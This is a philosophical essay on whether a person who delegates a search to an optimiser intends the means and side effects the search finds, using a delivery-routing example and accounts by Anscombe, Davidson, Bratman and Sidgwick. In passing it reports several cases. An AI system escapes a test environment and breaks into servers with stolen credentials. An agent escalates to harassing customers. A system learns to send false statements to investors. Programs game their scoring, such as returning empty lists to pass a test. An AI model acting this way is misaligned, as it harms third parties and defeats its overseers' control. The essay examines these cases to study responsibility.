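# Intended and Foreseen Outcomes of a Search Delegated to AI

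## Intention, foresight and delegated search

People increasingly use computer programs to search for the best way to reach a goal, a task they used to do in their heads. The person specifies what counts as best, and the program's plan may contain steps the person never thought of. Philosophers and lawyers have long distinguished the results a person intends from those the person only causes. Delegated search makes this distinction harder to draw because the person wants the result but the program picks the way to reach it.

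Take an invented example. The manager of a delivery firm tells a route-planning program to minimise average delivery time. The program compares four plans:

- Plan 1 stays on the main roads and keeps the drivers' rest breaks. Deliveries average 55 minutes.
- Plan 2 keeps the breaks but sends the vans down a street past a school, for an average of 49 minutes.
- Plan 3 stays on the main roads and skips the breaks, for 47 minutes.
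- Plan 4 skips the breaks and uses the school street, for 41 minutes.

The program returns Plan 4, which goes straight to the drivers' phones. The drivers now work without rest, and the children who cross that street are in more danger than the day before. The manager did not mention breaks or schools in the instruction. Did the manager intend either result?

### Ends, means and side effects

The manager is the *principal*, the person or organisation that sets the objective and starts the search. The *objective* is the quantity that the principal tells the program to maximise or minimise, here the average delivery time in minutes. The program is an *optimiser*, which compares candidate plans and returns the one that scores best on the objective. A real optimiser may compare millions of candidates or build a plan piece by piece, but four candidates are enough to show the problem.

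The *end* is what the principal ultimately wants, and it can differ from the objective. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, describes an American healthcare case in which designers had a risk-scoring algorithm optimise for past healthcare costs instead of health needs. The choice biased access to care management and left Black patients sicker than White ones. In the delivery example, the manager presumably wants customers to have their parcels sooner, so the gap between end and objective is small and treating short delivery times as the end does no harm.

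A *means* is an outcome that helps bring about the end, while a *side effect* is an outcome of the plan that contributes nothing to it. In Plan 4, skipping the breaks saves eight minutes and using the school street saves six, so both are means. The danger to the children is a side effect because it saves no time. The same plan would still average 41 minutes in August, when the school is empty. The drivers' tiredness is also a side effect, even though it results from skipping the breaks, which is a means.

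"Intended" and "foreseen" describe an outcome's role in a plan, not anyone's state of mind. This is easy to overlook when a person plans alone, because someone who takes a back street as a shortcut has normally thought of the shortcut. When the search is delegated, the plan can contain a means that the principal never thought of.

The program's score counts only minutes, so it would rank a street with a school level with an equally fast street without one. If the manager had told the program to keep the breaks, it would have produced Plan 2, which takes eight minutes longer. If the manager had told it to avoid the school street, it would have produced Plan 3, which takes six minutes longer. Both rules together would have produced Plan 1. The manager gave neither rule, and how to interpret that omission depends a good deal on what the manager had in mind at the time.

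### Intention, intentional action and intentionality

*Intention* is the state of aiming at an outcome, as an end or as a means to an end. An *intentional action* is something a person does on purpose. The two usually occur together, but they are distinct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three forms of intention: intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and intentional action. The manager may intend on Monday to bring delivery times down by Friday. On Tuesday the manager types the instruction with the intention of bringing them down, and types it intentionally.

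The same entry describes a case, close to one of the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's, in which a man is paid to pump water into the cistern of a house and carries on after he realises that the water is poisoned. According to the entry, he poisons the household intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires the harm. A person can also do what they intended without doing it intentionally, as when someone intends to skip breakfast and then skips it because they forget about it. Similarly, a manager who intends to cut delivery times does not do so intentionally if they fall because a public holiday has emptied the roads.

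Philosophers disagree about whether doing something intentionally always requires an intention to do that very thing. So even if the delivery manager endangered the children intentionally, it does not automatically follow that the manager intended to endanger them.

*Intentionality* is the property of being about something, and it differs from intention despite the similar spelling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the word to the Latin *tendere* and likens the mind to a bow whose arrows can point at different targets. Many mental states have intentionality, including beliefs, hopes, love, hatred and intentions. The manager's belief that a certain street runs past a school is about the street and the school, but the manager can hold it without intending anything towards the children. Words and pictures can also be about things when people use them to convey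 what they think, which is why there is a separate dispute over whether a program's objective has any meaning beyond what its users gave it.

Even careful writers can confuse "intentionality" with "intention." Hilbert refers to an unbroken "chain of intentionality" running from the objective to the output, but the argument is about a chain of human choices, which is intention in the ordinary sense. Hilbert's distinction between a goal and an intention is more useful here. A goal is what the function encodes, while an intention is the human act of choosing that function and standing behind it. In this usage, the route-planning program has a goal and the manager has an intention. It remains an open question how far the manager's intention extends into the details of the plan.

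### What the principal knew

An outcome is *foreseen* if the principal expects it, *suspected* if they think it may happen, and *unforeseen* if they never considered it.

Suspicion is probably the least familiar of these categories, though people reason with it all the time. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI system had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for information it needed to carry out a task. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026), Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the situation to a tiger owner leaving the cage unlocked. The owner did not intend whatever the tiger went on to do, but knew that it could do something bad. That state of mind is suspicion, though Nelson was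 not sure he would go so far as to call the models tigers without locks.

*Foreseeable* is a different kind of term from the others, though it resembles them. An outcome is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the principal's position would have expected it, whether or not the principal did. Because maps show schools, the danger to the children may well be foreseeable for a manager who never thought about it.

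A manager who has used optimisers before knows that they produce surprising plans. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, even says that people should expect unexpected outcomes from AI. But expecting some kind of surprise is much less specific than expecting vans outside a school, and it would be a stretch to say that the manager foresaw the danger on that basis alone. It is harder to say whether the general expectation amounts to suspicion.

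Foresight here also depends on what the principal knows when the search starts. If the manager reads Plan 4 before releasing it, the release is in effect a second decision, and the manager then foresees whatever the plan shows. Even so, a list of turnings and arrival times might reveal the missing breaks but nothing about the school.

Knowing about an outcome is also separate from wanting it. The Law Commission describes "reward hacking" as a system's optimising in a way that its developers did not intend, and potentially did not expect or want. A person can intend, expect or want an outcome without doing all three. The manager might expect the program to cut the breaks and dislike the idea. Or the manager might never have thought of it and be delighted to learn that it had happened, but that later delight would not mean the manager had been aiming at it.

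Crossing the two kinds of outcome with the three states of knowledge gives six cases.

| | Foreseen | Suspected | Unforeseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Means:** drivers skip their rest breaks | The manager expects the program to cut the breaks | The manager thinks the program may cut the breaks | The manager never considered the breaks |
| **Side effect:** children are in danger | The manager expects the route to endanger children | The manager thinks the route may endanger children | The manager never considered any danger to children |

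The cases classify outcomes, so a single plan can fall under several of them. Suppose a manager half expected the program to squeeze the drivers but had no idea where the schools were. The skipped breaks and the danger would then fall under different cases. The Hugging Face break-in belongs in the top row, since it helped with the task. Its column depends on what people at OpenAI had considered beforehand.

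The top right-hand case involves a means that the person has never thought of. People seldom use such a means when they carry out their own plans, so older discussions of intention had little reason to dwell on the case, but it becomes ordinary when they delegate the search.

### Three answers, and what depends on them

Each of the six cases has three candidate answers. The first is that the manager intended the outcome, because the manager asked for whatever plan gave the shortest time, and this is that plan.

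The second is that the manager merely caused the outcome, as a driver whose car breaks down might cause a traffic jam. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing AI agents to the people who run them, classes such cases as "unintentional harm", meaning harm from an agent whose operator does not seek the harmful outcome. In one example, an agent is instructed to reduce the number of customers who leave. It discovers that guilt-laden messages cut cancellations, and it escalates to harassment. The harassment is a means, like the skipped breaks, but the paper still counts it as unintentional because the operator did not seek it. The paper leaves open whether the operator ultimately bears responsibility.

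The third answer is that the manager did more than cause the outcome, having started a search for whatever would work, but never aimed at that outcome. Hilbert's view is closest to this. He accepts that people rarely intend the harmful output, and he bases responsibility on the intentional choices that made that category of output a foreseeable risk. The answer need not be the same in all six cases.

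Whether an outcome was intended matters most obviously for blame. Moral evaluation mainly concerns intentional action, according to the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, although people also deserve blame for some things they do unintentionally, such as injuring someone while driving drunk. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) likewise ties the degree of responsibility to whether an action was intentional, accidental or negligent.

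Experiments suggest that how people assign blame depends on who chose the means. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave 50 people a story in which a user tells an AI system to generate money and the system does so by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. In a second study, one group read a version in which the user also specified the hacking. That group rated the AI's blame at 47 and the user's at 87.

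These were short fictional stories about a flagrant crime, and the participants rated blame, not intention, so their ratings cannot show that the user in the first story intended nothing. The 45 also doesn't mean that participants considered this user free of blame, given that all the user did was ask for money.

Knowing whether a harm was intended does not by itself settle who is to blame. The doctrine of double effect holds that a harm may sometimes be permissible as a side effect when it would be wrong as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the example of a surgeon who amputates a limb to save a life. The surgeon causes the damage as a means and may do nothing wrong. In another example, a doctor who treated the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine could not defend it by saying that the death was merely foreseen.

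The same problem arises in assigning credit for good outcomes. The Law Commission notes that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, once won with a strategy that expert observers had thought unwise. Nobody had expressly taught it the strategy. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, although they did not work out each structure themselves.

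If the delivery manager collects a bonus for the fourteen minutes saved but denies responsibility for the skipped breaks, the drivers may reasonably object that eight of those minutes came from the breaks. The manager can partly answer that the shorter time was the goal, and that a person can aim at a goal without having every step towards it in mind. That supports giving the manager credit for the shorter time, but not for the cleverness of the route.

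In law, whether an outcome was intended or foreseen can decide whether there is an offence. Most criminal offences require a particular state of mind, and the Law Commission stresses that this must be the person's, not the AI system's. It imagines a company whose AI system handles all messages to investors and learns that false statements persuade more of them. No employee checks the messages. The relevant English offence requires that the company knew of the false statements or was reckless about them, which means being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it. The company did not foresee that the system would use false statements as a means of persuasion, so a prosecutor may struggle to prove either knowledge or recklessness. Recklessness would be easier to prove if somebody at the company had suspected the false statements.

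American hacking law has a similar split. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentional access to a computer without authorisation, and Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) notes that one of the Act's provisions has a standard of recklessness. According to the Los Angeles Times, FBI director Kash Patel suggested to Congress that the bureau should go after people who create such models intending to commit a crime. Under that approach, the choice between the three answers matters a great deal.

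The distinction between intended and foreseen outcomes matters less in some civil cases. California's AB 316, which Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* cites with approval, stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue about causation and about whether the harm was foreseeable, so a civil case in California against a delivery manager might focus more on what the manager could have foreseen from the map than on what the manager intended.

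## What makes an outcome intended

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to intend something, but some of their accounts are precise enough to test whether the delivery manager intended an outcome. This section covers four, by Elizabeth Anscombe, Donald Davidson, Michael Bratman and Henry Sidgwick. The four accounts agree about outcomes the manager never thought of and differ most over those the manager foresaw but did not need.

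### Anscombe: the question "Why?"

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. If a colleague asks the manager "Why are you typing that?" and the manager answers "To get the parcels out faster", the answer gives a reason, so the typing is intentional. It would also be intentional if the manager answered "No particular reason", because someone who gives that answer accepts the question. The question does not apply if the manager can truthfully answer "I did not know I was doing that".

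One action can have many descriptions, and a person may know about it under only some of them. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Oedipus, who struck a person intentionally and struck his father unintentionally with a single blow. By running the search, the manager both cuts delivery times and deprives the drivers of rest. If the manager never thought about breaks, the action is intentional only under the description "cutting delivery times".

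Anscombe also cares about how the person knows what they are doing. Someone opening a window knows it without having to watch themselves. Someone who realises they are humming only when they hear it has found out as a bystander would, and the question "Why?" does not apply. A manager who learns of the missing breaks from the drivers' logs is in the same position.

This requirement complicates the seemingly easy case of a manager who expects the program to cut the breaks. Anscombe distinguishes an expression of intention from an estimate of the future by the justification a person would give for it. "The breaks will go, because these programs squeeze out idle time" is a forecast based on evidence, and a rival firm could make it just as well. "The breaks are going, because we need the eight minutes" gives a reason for acting. Only a manager who would say something like the second statement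 passes the test. A manager who only suspects that the breaks will go lacks the required knowledge.

The closest case to a foreseen side effect is the man pumping poisoned water. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he poisons the household intentionally, but Anscombe holds that if he says he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job, this is not the kind of answer that marks an intentional action. A manager who foresees the danger at the school and says "I was only trying to get the times down" is giving the same kind of answer. The answer has to be true, since a manager with a grudge against the school could use the same words.

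Another of Anscombe's examples compares a man's shopping list with a list made by a detective who follows him round the shop. If what the man buys differs from the detective's list, the mistake is in the list, but if it differs from his own list, the mistake is in what he bought. The manager's instruction is like a shopping list whose only item is the shortest possible delivery time. By that list, a plan averaging 55 minutes would be a mistake when one averaging 41 was available. Neither skipping breaks nor taking them would be a mistake, because breaks are not on the list.

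### Davidson: a desire and a belief

In "Actions, Reasons and Causes" (1963), the philosopher Donald Davidson explained acting for a reason in terms of two attitudes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, the person favours actions with some feature and believes that this action has that feature. The manager favours actions that shorten delivery times and believes that running the program will shorten them, so the manager runs it intentionally.

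In Davidson's example, a man moves his finger once and thereby flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. He has no beliefs about a prowler, so he has no reason to alert one and does not do so intentionally. Breaks that the manager never considered are unintended for the same reason.

If the manager expects the program to skip the breaks and knows that this saves time, the manager has both the belief and the favourable attitude, so the outcome passes the test for being intended. The foreseen danger to the children does not pass, because the manager believes that the route will endanger them but has no favourable attitude towards the danger, which does not shorten delivery times.

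Davidson thinks a person can do something intentionally without being certain of succeeding. In a later example, retold in *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman 1984), a typist tries to make ten carbon copies at once but doubts that it will work. If it works in the way the typist was trying to make it work, the typist has made ten copies intentionally. The case counts against Anscombe's claim that people know what they are doing when they do it intentionally. It also means that a manager who only suspects that the breaks will go might still get rid of them intentionally. But the manager would have to be trying to get rid of them, as the typist was trying to make ten copies, for example by choosing this program over a gentler one because it might remove the breaks.

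Davidson came to think that his early account, which explained action by a desire and a belief, was incomplete. A person can intend to write a book review before opening the book, when there is no action yet to explain. In 1978 he accepted that intention is sometimes a state of its own, and that the same state can be present once the person starts to act. Most philosophers of action have followed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

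### Bratman: what an intention does in a plan

According to Bratman, people settle on plans in advance so that they can coordinate what they do over time, and intentions are the parts of those plans. This is why intentions have to be consistent with one another in a way that desires do not. Someone can want to play basketball and to finish a paper today while knowing that there isn't time for both, but it would be irrational to intend both.

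Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) develops this into a three-part test. People who intend an outcome work out how to bring it about, rule out other plans that would conflict with it, and keep track of whether it is happening, adjusting what they do if it isn't.

Bratman discusses a marathon runner who believes that the race will wear down their sneakers. The runner plans how to get to the track by nine, but does not plan how to wear down the sneakers. Bratman concludes that the runner does not intend the wear. But he thinks we would say that the runner wears the sneakers down intentionally if they are a family heirloom and the runner consciously notes the damage during the race.

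The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* quotes the book's best-known example at length. Terror Bomber bombs a school to kill the children and terrorise the population. Strategic Bomber bombs a munitions plant, knowing that the explosion will also destroy the school next door. On what Bratman calls the commonsense view, only Terror Bomber intends the children's deaths. If the children had left the night before, Terror Bomber would need a new target, while Strategic Bomber could go ahead as planned and would be glad they were gone. The manager who foresees danger outside the school resembles Strategic Bomber, since an empty street would suit the manager just as well.

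The foreseen cuts to drivers' breaks are harder to classify. They are a means, like the deaths in Terror Bomber's plan, but Terror Bomber chose the school himself. A manager who expects the program to cut the breaks may plan only to run it and send out whatever it returns. That plan does not require the manager to make sure that nobody rests. If a driver stops for twenty minutes, a manager who watches only the average may not notice. If the drivers' union asks for guaranteed breaks from next month, the manager may agree and let the program work around them.

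Another of Bratman's examples supports this reading. A skilled basketball player intends to shoot a jump shot and knows this involves stopping on the left foot. Bratman says the player need not intend the stop, because people plan at a level of detail that suits their skills. The player may still stop on that foot intentionally, most clearly if they notice it and have a reason to care, such as a recent injury. By analogy, a manager who leaves the details to a program could deprive the drivers of their breaks intentionally without intending to. The analogy is imperfect because the player has practised the movement, whereas the program may fill in a detail the manager would have refused. A manager who reads Plan 4, orders a resting driver back on the road and turns down the union to protect the average clearly passes all three parts of the test.

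Bratman argues that people can do something intentionally without intending to do it. Suppose someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. The player knows that the games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, but each shot is difficult, so trying for both is still sensible. Suppose the player skilfully hits target 1. The player surely hits it intentionally. If that required an intention to hit target 1, the player must also have intended to hit target 2, having tried just as hard for it. It would be irrational to have both intentions while knowing that they could not both succeed. But the player has done nothing irrational, so the player did not have those intentions, and perhaps intended only to try for each target.

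For a similar reason, suspecting an outcome cannot be enough for intending it. Suppose the manager thinks the program may return Plan 2, which keeps the breaks, or Plan 3, which skips them. If suspicion were enough, the manager would intend the drivers both to rest and not to rest. But a manager can be unsure which plan the program will return without having contradictory intentions.

### Sidgwick: everything foreseen

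Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, had a wider notion of what is intentional. As Bratman notes, he distinguished "directly" intentional consequences from "obliquely" intentional ones, which a person expects but which play no part in moving them to act. The term "oblique intention" comes from this distinction.

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick proposed that exact moral and legal discussion should treat as intended all the consequences that a person foresees as certain or probable. His reason was that people cannot escape responsibility for a bad result they foresaw by pleading that they did not desire it.

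Sidgwick's test is the easiest of the four to apply, because it depends only on what the manager expected. Foreseen breaks and foreseen danger both count as intended, even though only one of them saves time. Suspected outcomes count if the manager thought them probable, but not if they seemed remote. Criminal courts use a related but narrower test, virtual certainty.

The drawback of Sidgwick's definition is that Terror Bomber and Strategic Bomber intend the same deaths, and every marathon runner who expects to wear out a pair of shoes intends to do so. Sidgwick could reply that he was defining a term for moral and legal use, not describing anyone's psychology. But Bratman offers a way to serve both purposes without stretching the word. Our concern with responsibility can influence what we say a person did *intentionally*, while what the person *intended* remains a fact about their mind.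 This seems better, because it allows the drivers and parents to hold the manager responsible for everything the manager foresaw without claiming that the manager aimed at all of it.

### Where the verdicts part

The table applies the four tests to the six cases. Anscombe's and Davidson's tests concern whether the manager brings the outcome about intentionally, while Bratman's and Sidgwick's concern whether the manager intends it.

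| | Anscombe | Davidson | Bratman | Sidgwick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Skipped breaks, foreseen** | Yes, if saving time is the manager's reason for them | Yes, if the manager knows they save time | Only if the manager plans around them | Yes |
| **Skipped breaks, suspected** | No | Only if the manager is trying for them | Only if the manager plans around them | Yes, if probable |
| **Skipped breaks, unforeseen** | No | No | No | No |
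| **Danger to children, foreseen** | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Danger to children, suspected** | No | No | No | Yes, if probable |
| **Danger to children, unforeseen** | No | No | No | No |

The sources disagree most clearly about the danger that the manager foresees, which only Sidgwick counts as intended. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Bratman and the Stanford Encyclopedia both allow that a person can bring about a foreseen side effect intentionally without intending it.

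A means that the manager never foresaw is unintended under all four tests, because even Sidgwick's definition, the widest, covers only what a person foresees.

### The argument from ignorance

A short argument lies behind this agreement, and the manager could use it as a defence:

1. To intend an outcome, a person must have it in mind.
2. The manager never had skipped breaks in mind.
3. So the manager did not intend the drivers to skip their breaks.

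The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them.

Premise 1 is false if having something in mind means consciously thinking about it at the time. Bratman describes planning to stop at a bookstore on the way home while knowing that, once on the bike, he tends to go into "automatic pilot". He intends to stop, even if he spends the ride thinking about something else. Anscombe likewise says that an account of someone's practical reasoning describes an order in what they do, not a series of thoughts they had.

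The premise is much more plausible if it requires only that the outcome figure somewhere in what the person believes, wants or plans. The cyclist's stop at the bookstore meets this condition. Even an unconscious intention would meet it, because an unconscious wish to exhaust the drivers is still a wish about the drivers. Davidson's typist also meets it, because the typist is trying to make ten copies while doubting that ten will come out. So a person can intend something while doubting that it will happen, but it is hard to see how they could intend something they have never considered in any form.

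One might object that the manager did have Plan 4 in mind, under the description "the fastest plan", and that the fastest plan skips the breaks. In a similar case from Bratman, you shoot at the only target in front of you, knowing that it is either target 1 or target 2 but unable to see the label on its back. You hit it, and it turns out to be target 1. Bratman finds it plausible that you intentionally hit one of the two targets but did not intentionally hit target 1. By the same reasoning, the manager intentionally obtained the fastest plan but did not intentionally obtain a plan without breaks. This answers the objection only if someone can intend to get "whatever is fastest" without intending the details of the plan that turns out to be fastest, which some philosophers would dispute.

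Premise 2 is about one manager's state of mind. The manager knows that breaks take time and that the program looks for ways to save time. Together these beliefs suggest that the breaks are at risk, but a manager who never put them together need not have believed that, just as someone who knows the axioms of geometry need not believe every theorem. Some conclusions, however, are so obvious that people count as believing them without having thought about them. For example, most people believe that an elephant will not fit in a delivery van, though few have thought about it.

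A rough way to tell the difference is to imagine someone asking the manager, just before the search began, "Will it cut the breaks?" Premise 2 is probably true if the question would have surprised the manager, and doubtful if the manager would have said "Well, obviously". A question about the danger to the children is more likely to have surprised the manager, because expecting that danger would also require knowing which streets the program might choose and what was on them.

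Premise 2 can also stop being true. Suppose the manager gives no thought to breaks on Tuesday, hears the drivers complain on Wednesday and leaves the program running. The argument applies to the breaks the drivers missed on Tuesday, but not to the ones they miss on Thursday. By then the manager expects them to miss their breaks and keeps the plan anyway, so those missed breaks count as foreseen.

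### Practical knowledge and the person who only sets an objective

Anscombe used the term *practical knowledge* for the knowledge people have of their own intentional actions without observing them. *Conceptualizing Agency* (Zhang and Varshney, 2025) argues that AI tools reduce this knowledge. In its example, a man sketching a robot can say why he moves his pencil as he does. He then uses an AI tool to generate the robot's arm. When someone asks why he shaded it that way, he can only say that the AI rendered it like that. A full technical account of the software might not help him, because it could be correct and still contain nothing he would recognise as a reason.

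The sketcher had practical knowledge of the drawing before he turned to the tool. Someone who only sets an objective may have no such knowledge to lose. Anscombe's model of practical knowledge is a man who directs the construction of a building he cannot see, purely by giving orders. Özaltun (2016), in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, stresses that his orders have to settle each step as it comes up, which is why he, and not the workmen, is the agent who builds the house. The delivery manager, by contrast, settles only the objective.

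On this model, the manager has practical knowledge of starting the search and of trying to shorten delivery times, but not of the skipped breaks or the school street. Özaltun argues that practical knowledge covers what actually happens, while others limit it to what the person intends or is trying to do. On either view, the manager who never considered the breaks lacks practical knowledge of skipping them.

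Whether the program has weakened the manager's practical knowledge therefore depends on how the routes were planned before. A manager who drew them up by hand knew why each van turned where it did and has lost that knowledge, but a manager who told a human dispatcher to speed things up never had it.

Zhang and Varshney would say that the second manager has lost something too, the ability to defer to another person's knowledge. A sailor hauling a rope in a storm may not know the whole plan, but the captain does, and the sailor can explain the hauling by what the crew is doing. Likewise, the manager could once have referred a question about the breaks to the dispatcher, who had a reason for cutting them. Zhang and Varshney hold that nobody can defer to an AI system in this way, because it lacks consciousness and understanding.

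In the unforeseen case, nobody at the firm had a reason for skipping the breaks when the plan went out. The manager can later find out why the plan skips them by running the search again with the breaks protected and seeing the average rise by eight minutes. But the manager learns this by observation after the event, so it does not restore practical knowledge in Anscombe's sense.

The argument about deference also relies heavily on the claim about consciousness, and Zhang and Varshney acknowledge that the question of whether AI can be a genuine "other" needs stronger theoretical grounds. They report no experiments, leave the measurement of practical knowledge to future work, and say that their design proposals need testing. One of those proposals, taken from an earlier book, is that people should learn every step of a process before they automate it. A manager who had planned a few weeks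 of routes by hand would have had to fit in the drivers' breaks, and could not easily claim afterwards never to have thought of them.

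## Whether choosing an objective means intending whatever achieves it

The argument from ignorance works only if the manager can intend to get "whatever is fastest" without intending the details of the fastest plan. People seem to have intentions like that all the time. But there is a short argument that anyone who starts a search intends whatever it finds.

### Some solution and this solution

In 1956 the philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out that "I want a sloop" can mean two things. The speaker may have a particular boat in mind, or may want any sloop at all, which Quine called wanting "relief from slooplessness". Intentions can be general or particular in the same way:

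- **General:** the manager intends that the firm use some plan or other that shortens delivery times.
- **Particular:** there is a certain plan, such as Plan 4, and the manager intends that the firm use it.

The particular intention does not follow from the general one. People who do their own searching form the particular intention when they choose. A buyer who signs the papers for a boat called the *Mary Ann* intends to buy the *Mary Ann*. Delegation can remove that choice. If Plan 4 goes straight to the drivers' phones, the firm uses a plan that nobody there chose.

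The gap is clearer in a real search with a welcome result. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs by trial and selection. The user supplies a starting program, which can be crude, and a function that scores candidates. Large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text, propose changes to the code, and the system builds on the versions that score better. A diagram in the paper shows the human defining "What?" and AlphaEvolve figuring out "How?".

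One task was to multiply two 4×4 matrices, which are square grids of sixteen numbers. The textbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that, applied twice, takes 49. For 56 years nobody found a method with fewer that worked for ordinary numbers and that people could reuse on larger matrices. AlphaEvolve found one with 48, for matrices of complex numbers (numbers that can include the square root of −1).

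The team scored each program by the lowest number of multiplications it reached and by how many of its random starts reached that number. It also rounded the entries to whole and half numbers so that the procedure would be exact. But none of these choices specified the 48 multiplications that the search found. In VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, Matej Balog, one of the researchers, said they were surprised to do better than AlphaTensor, DeepMind's earlier and more specialised system.

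Other procedures would have served just as well. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) gives one that uses no complex numbers. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives another, with 48 multiplications and 204 other operations, that works in any number system that allows division by two. The team would have had what it was looking for if AlphaEvolve had returned either of these in May 2025, so it is hard to see how the team could have been aiming at the one it got.

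### Results that met the objective and nobody wanted

The AlphaEvolve team was pleased with its result. Researchers in digital evolution, who evolve programs or simulated creatures by copying, varying and selecting them, have often been less pleased with theirs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from the field, some from the 1990s.

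In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could move across land, scoring each one by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motion, but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them somersaulting to get further. Researchers tested a program-repair system on a faulty sorting program by checking whether the numbers in the program's output were in order. The system changed the program so that it always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers to be out of order. A search for better lens systems found one that beat earlier designs by a factor of two but contained a lens more than 20 metres thick.

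Choosing an objective doesn't mean intending whatever scores best on it. Sims chose average speed as deliberately as the delivery manager chose average delivery time. His creatures scored best by falling over, but he clearly didn't intend that, and he changed the set-up to stop it.

But Sims's end was creatures that could move about, and falling over did not serve that end, however well it scored. The skipped breaks are different because they do get parcels to customers sooner. So the better argument starts from the principal's end rather than from the objective.

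### The transmission argument

Applied to a manager who never considered the breaks, the argument goes like this:

1. The manager intends to shorten delivery times.
2. The manager authorises whatever means the search finds.
3. The search finds that skipping the breaks is a means to shorter delivery times.
4. So the manager intends the drivers to skip their breaks.

On this view, someone who intends an end also intends the means to it, as people often do when they plan for themselves. Kant held that whoever wills an end also wills, so far as they are rational, the indispensable means within their power. But skipping the breaks is not indispensable, since Plan 2 keeps them and is still faster than Plan 1. Kant's principle also describes what people rationally should will, which is not always what they do will. It requires a manager who knows that only one means will work to adopt it or give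 up the end. It is much less informative about a manager who has never thought of the means.

The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 2, where "authorises" can mean two things. If it means *permits*, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a person can permit something without intending it. A parent who tells the babysitter to eat anything in the fridge permits the babysitter to eat the last egg, but does not intend that anyone eat it. If "authorises" means *adopts as part of the manager's own plan*, the conclusion follows, but premise 2 then assumes what the argument was meant to prove, that the manager intends each means the search finds.

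Even the permission may be narrower than it sounds. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, say that a person can give an AI system an end goal and some constraints and leave it to develop the means. Their example is a driverless taxi, which would be of little use if the passenger had to specify every action. The passenger presumably permits any sensible route but not driving along the pavement, even if they don't say so. The manager's silence about breaks could be permission to skip them or an oversight.

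The most direct objection to the conclusion is that the skipped breaks never guided the manager's reasoning. The manager did not weigh them against anything, choose the program because of them or, in Bratman's terms, plan around them. An intention that plays no part in someone's thoughts or actions does not seem to be a real intention.

A defender of the argument can reply that the manager has a standing intention to use any means the search finds, and that this intention did guide the manager's reasoning, because it is why the manager had the program send plans straight to the phones. People do have intentions like this. Someone who always orders the dish of the day intends to eat whatever it is. If today's dish is mackerel, does this person intend, before lunch, to eat mackerel?

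It seems more accurate to say that the diner intends to eat the dish of the day, which happens to be mackerel. If the kitchen switched to cod at noon, cod would satisfy the same intention equally well. Once the plate arrives and the diner starts eating, they do intend to eat mackerel. The manager's standing intention is also real but general. A plan that kept the breaks and averaged 40 minutes would have satisfied it even better than Plan 4. It leads to a particular intention about the breaks only when the manager learns that the breaks are gone and carries on.

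The reply has more force against a manager who thinks, "Whatever it takes, and I don't care if the drivers suffer." This manager is prepared to use harmful means and has considered harm to the drivers, at least in general terms. That is a worse intention, and it probably moves the case from unforeseen to suspected. But the manager still intends to use harmful means only if they turn out to be fastest, which is different from intending that drivers skip breaks.

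The transmission argument becomes harder to believe when one search runs inside another. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), researchers wanted to lower the upper bound on a number that measures how quickly the work of multiplying matrices grows with their size. They had AlphaEvolve rewrite an optimisation program, which then ran for about five hours and produced a bound. If the transmission argument is right, the researchers intended every change to the code and every number in the solution the rewritten program found.

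### Whether the manager would have kept it

Another proposal is that the manager intends a means if they would keep it after learning about it. This gives sensible results in the cases above. The AlphaEvolve team kept and published its 48-multiplication method, while Sims got rid of his falling creatures. The proposal also prevents a manager from avoiding a charge of intention simply by not reading the plan.

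But people would also keep many outcomes that they never intended. If a public holiday empties the roads, the manager will happily keep the shorter times. Limiting the test to outcomes of the manager's own search does not solve the problem, because the manager may acquire new reasons in the meantime. Suppose that by Wednesday the firm has promised its customers an average of 41 minutes. The manager then learns about the breaks and keeps Plan 4 so that the firm can meet its promise. That decision tells us little about what the manager was aiming at on Tuesday, because the promise gave the manager a new reason to keep the plan.

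The test can also fail in the other direction. A manager who orders the drivers to skip their breaks intends them to do so when giving the order, even if the manager would withdraw it after meeting an exhausted driver.

The underlying problem with the test is that it depends on what the manager would decide with information they did not have. A manager who approves an outcome on learning of it can begin to intend it then, but this does not mean they intended it when they chose the objective.

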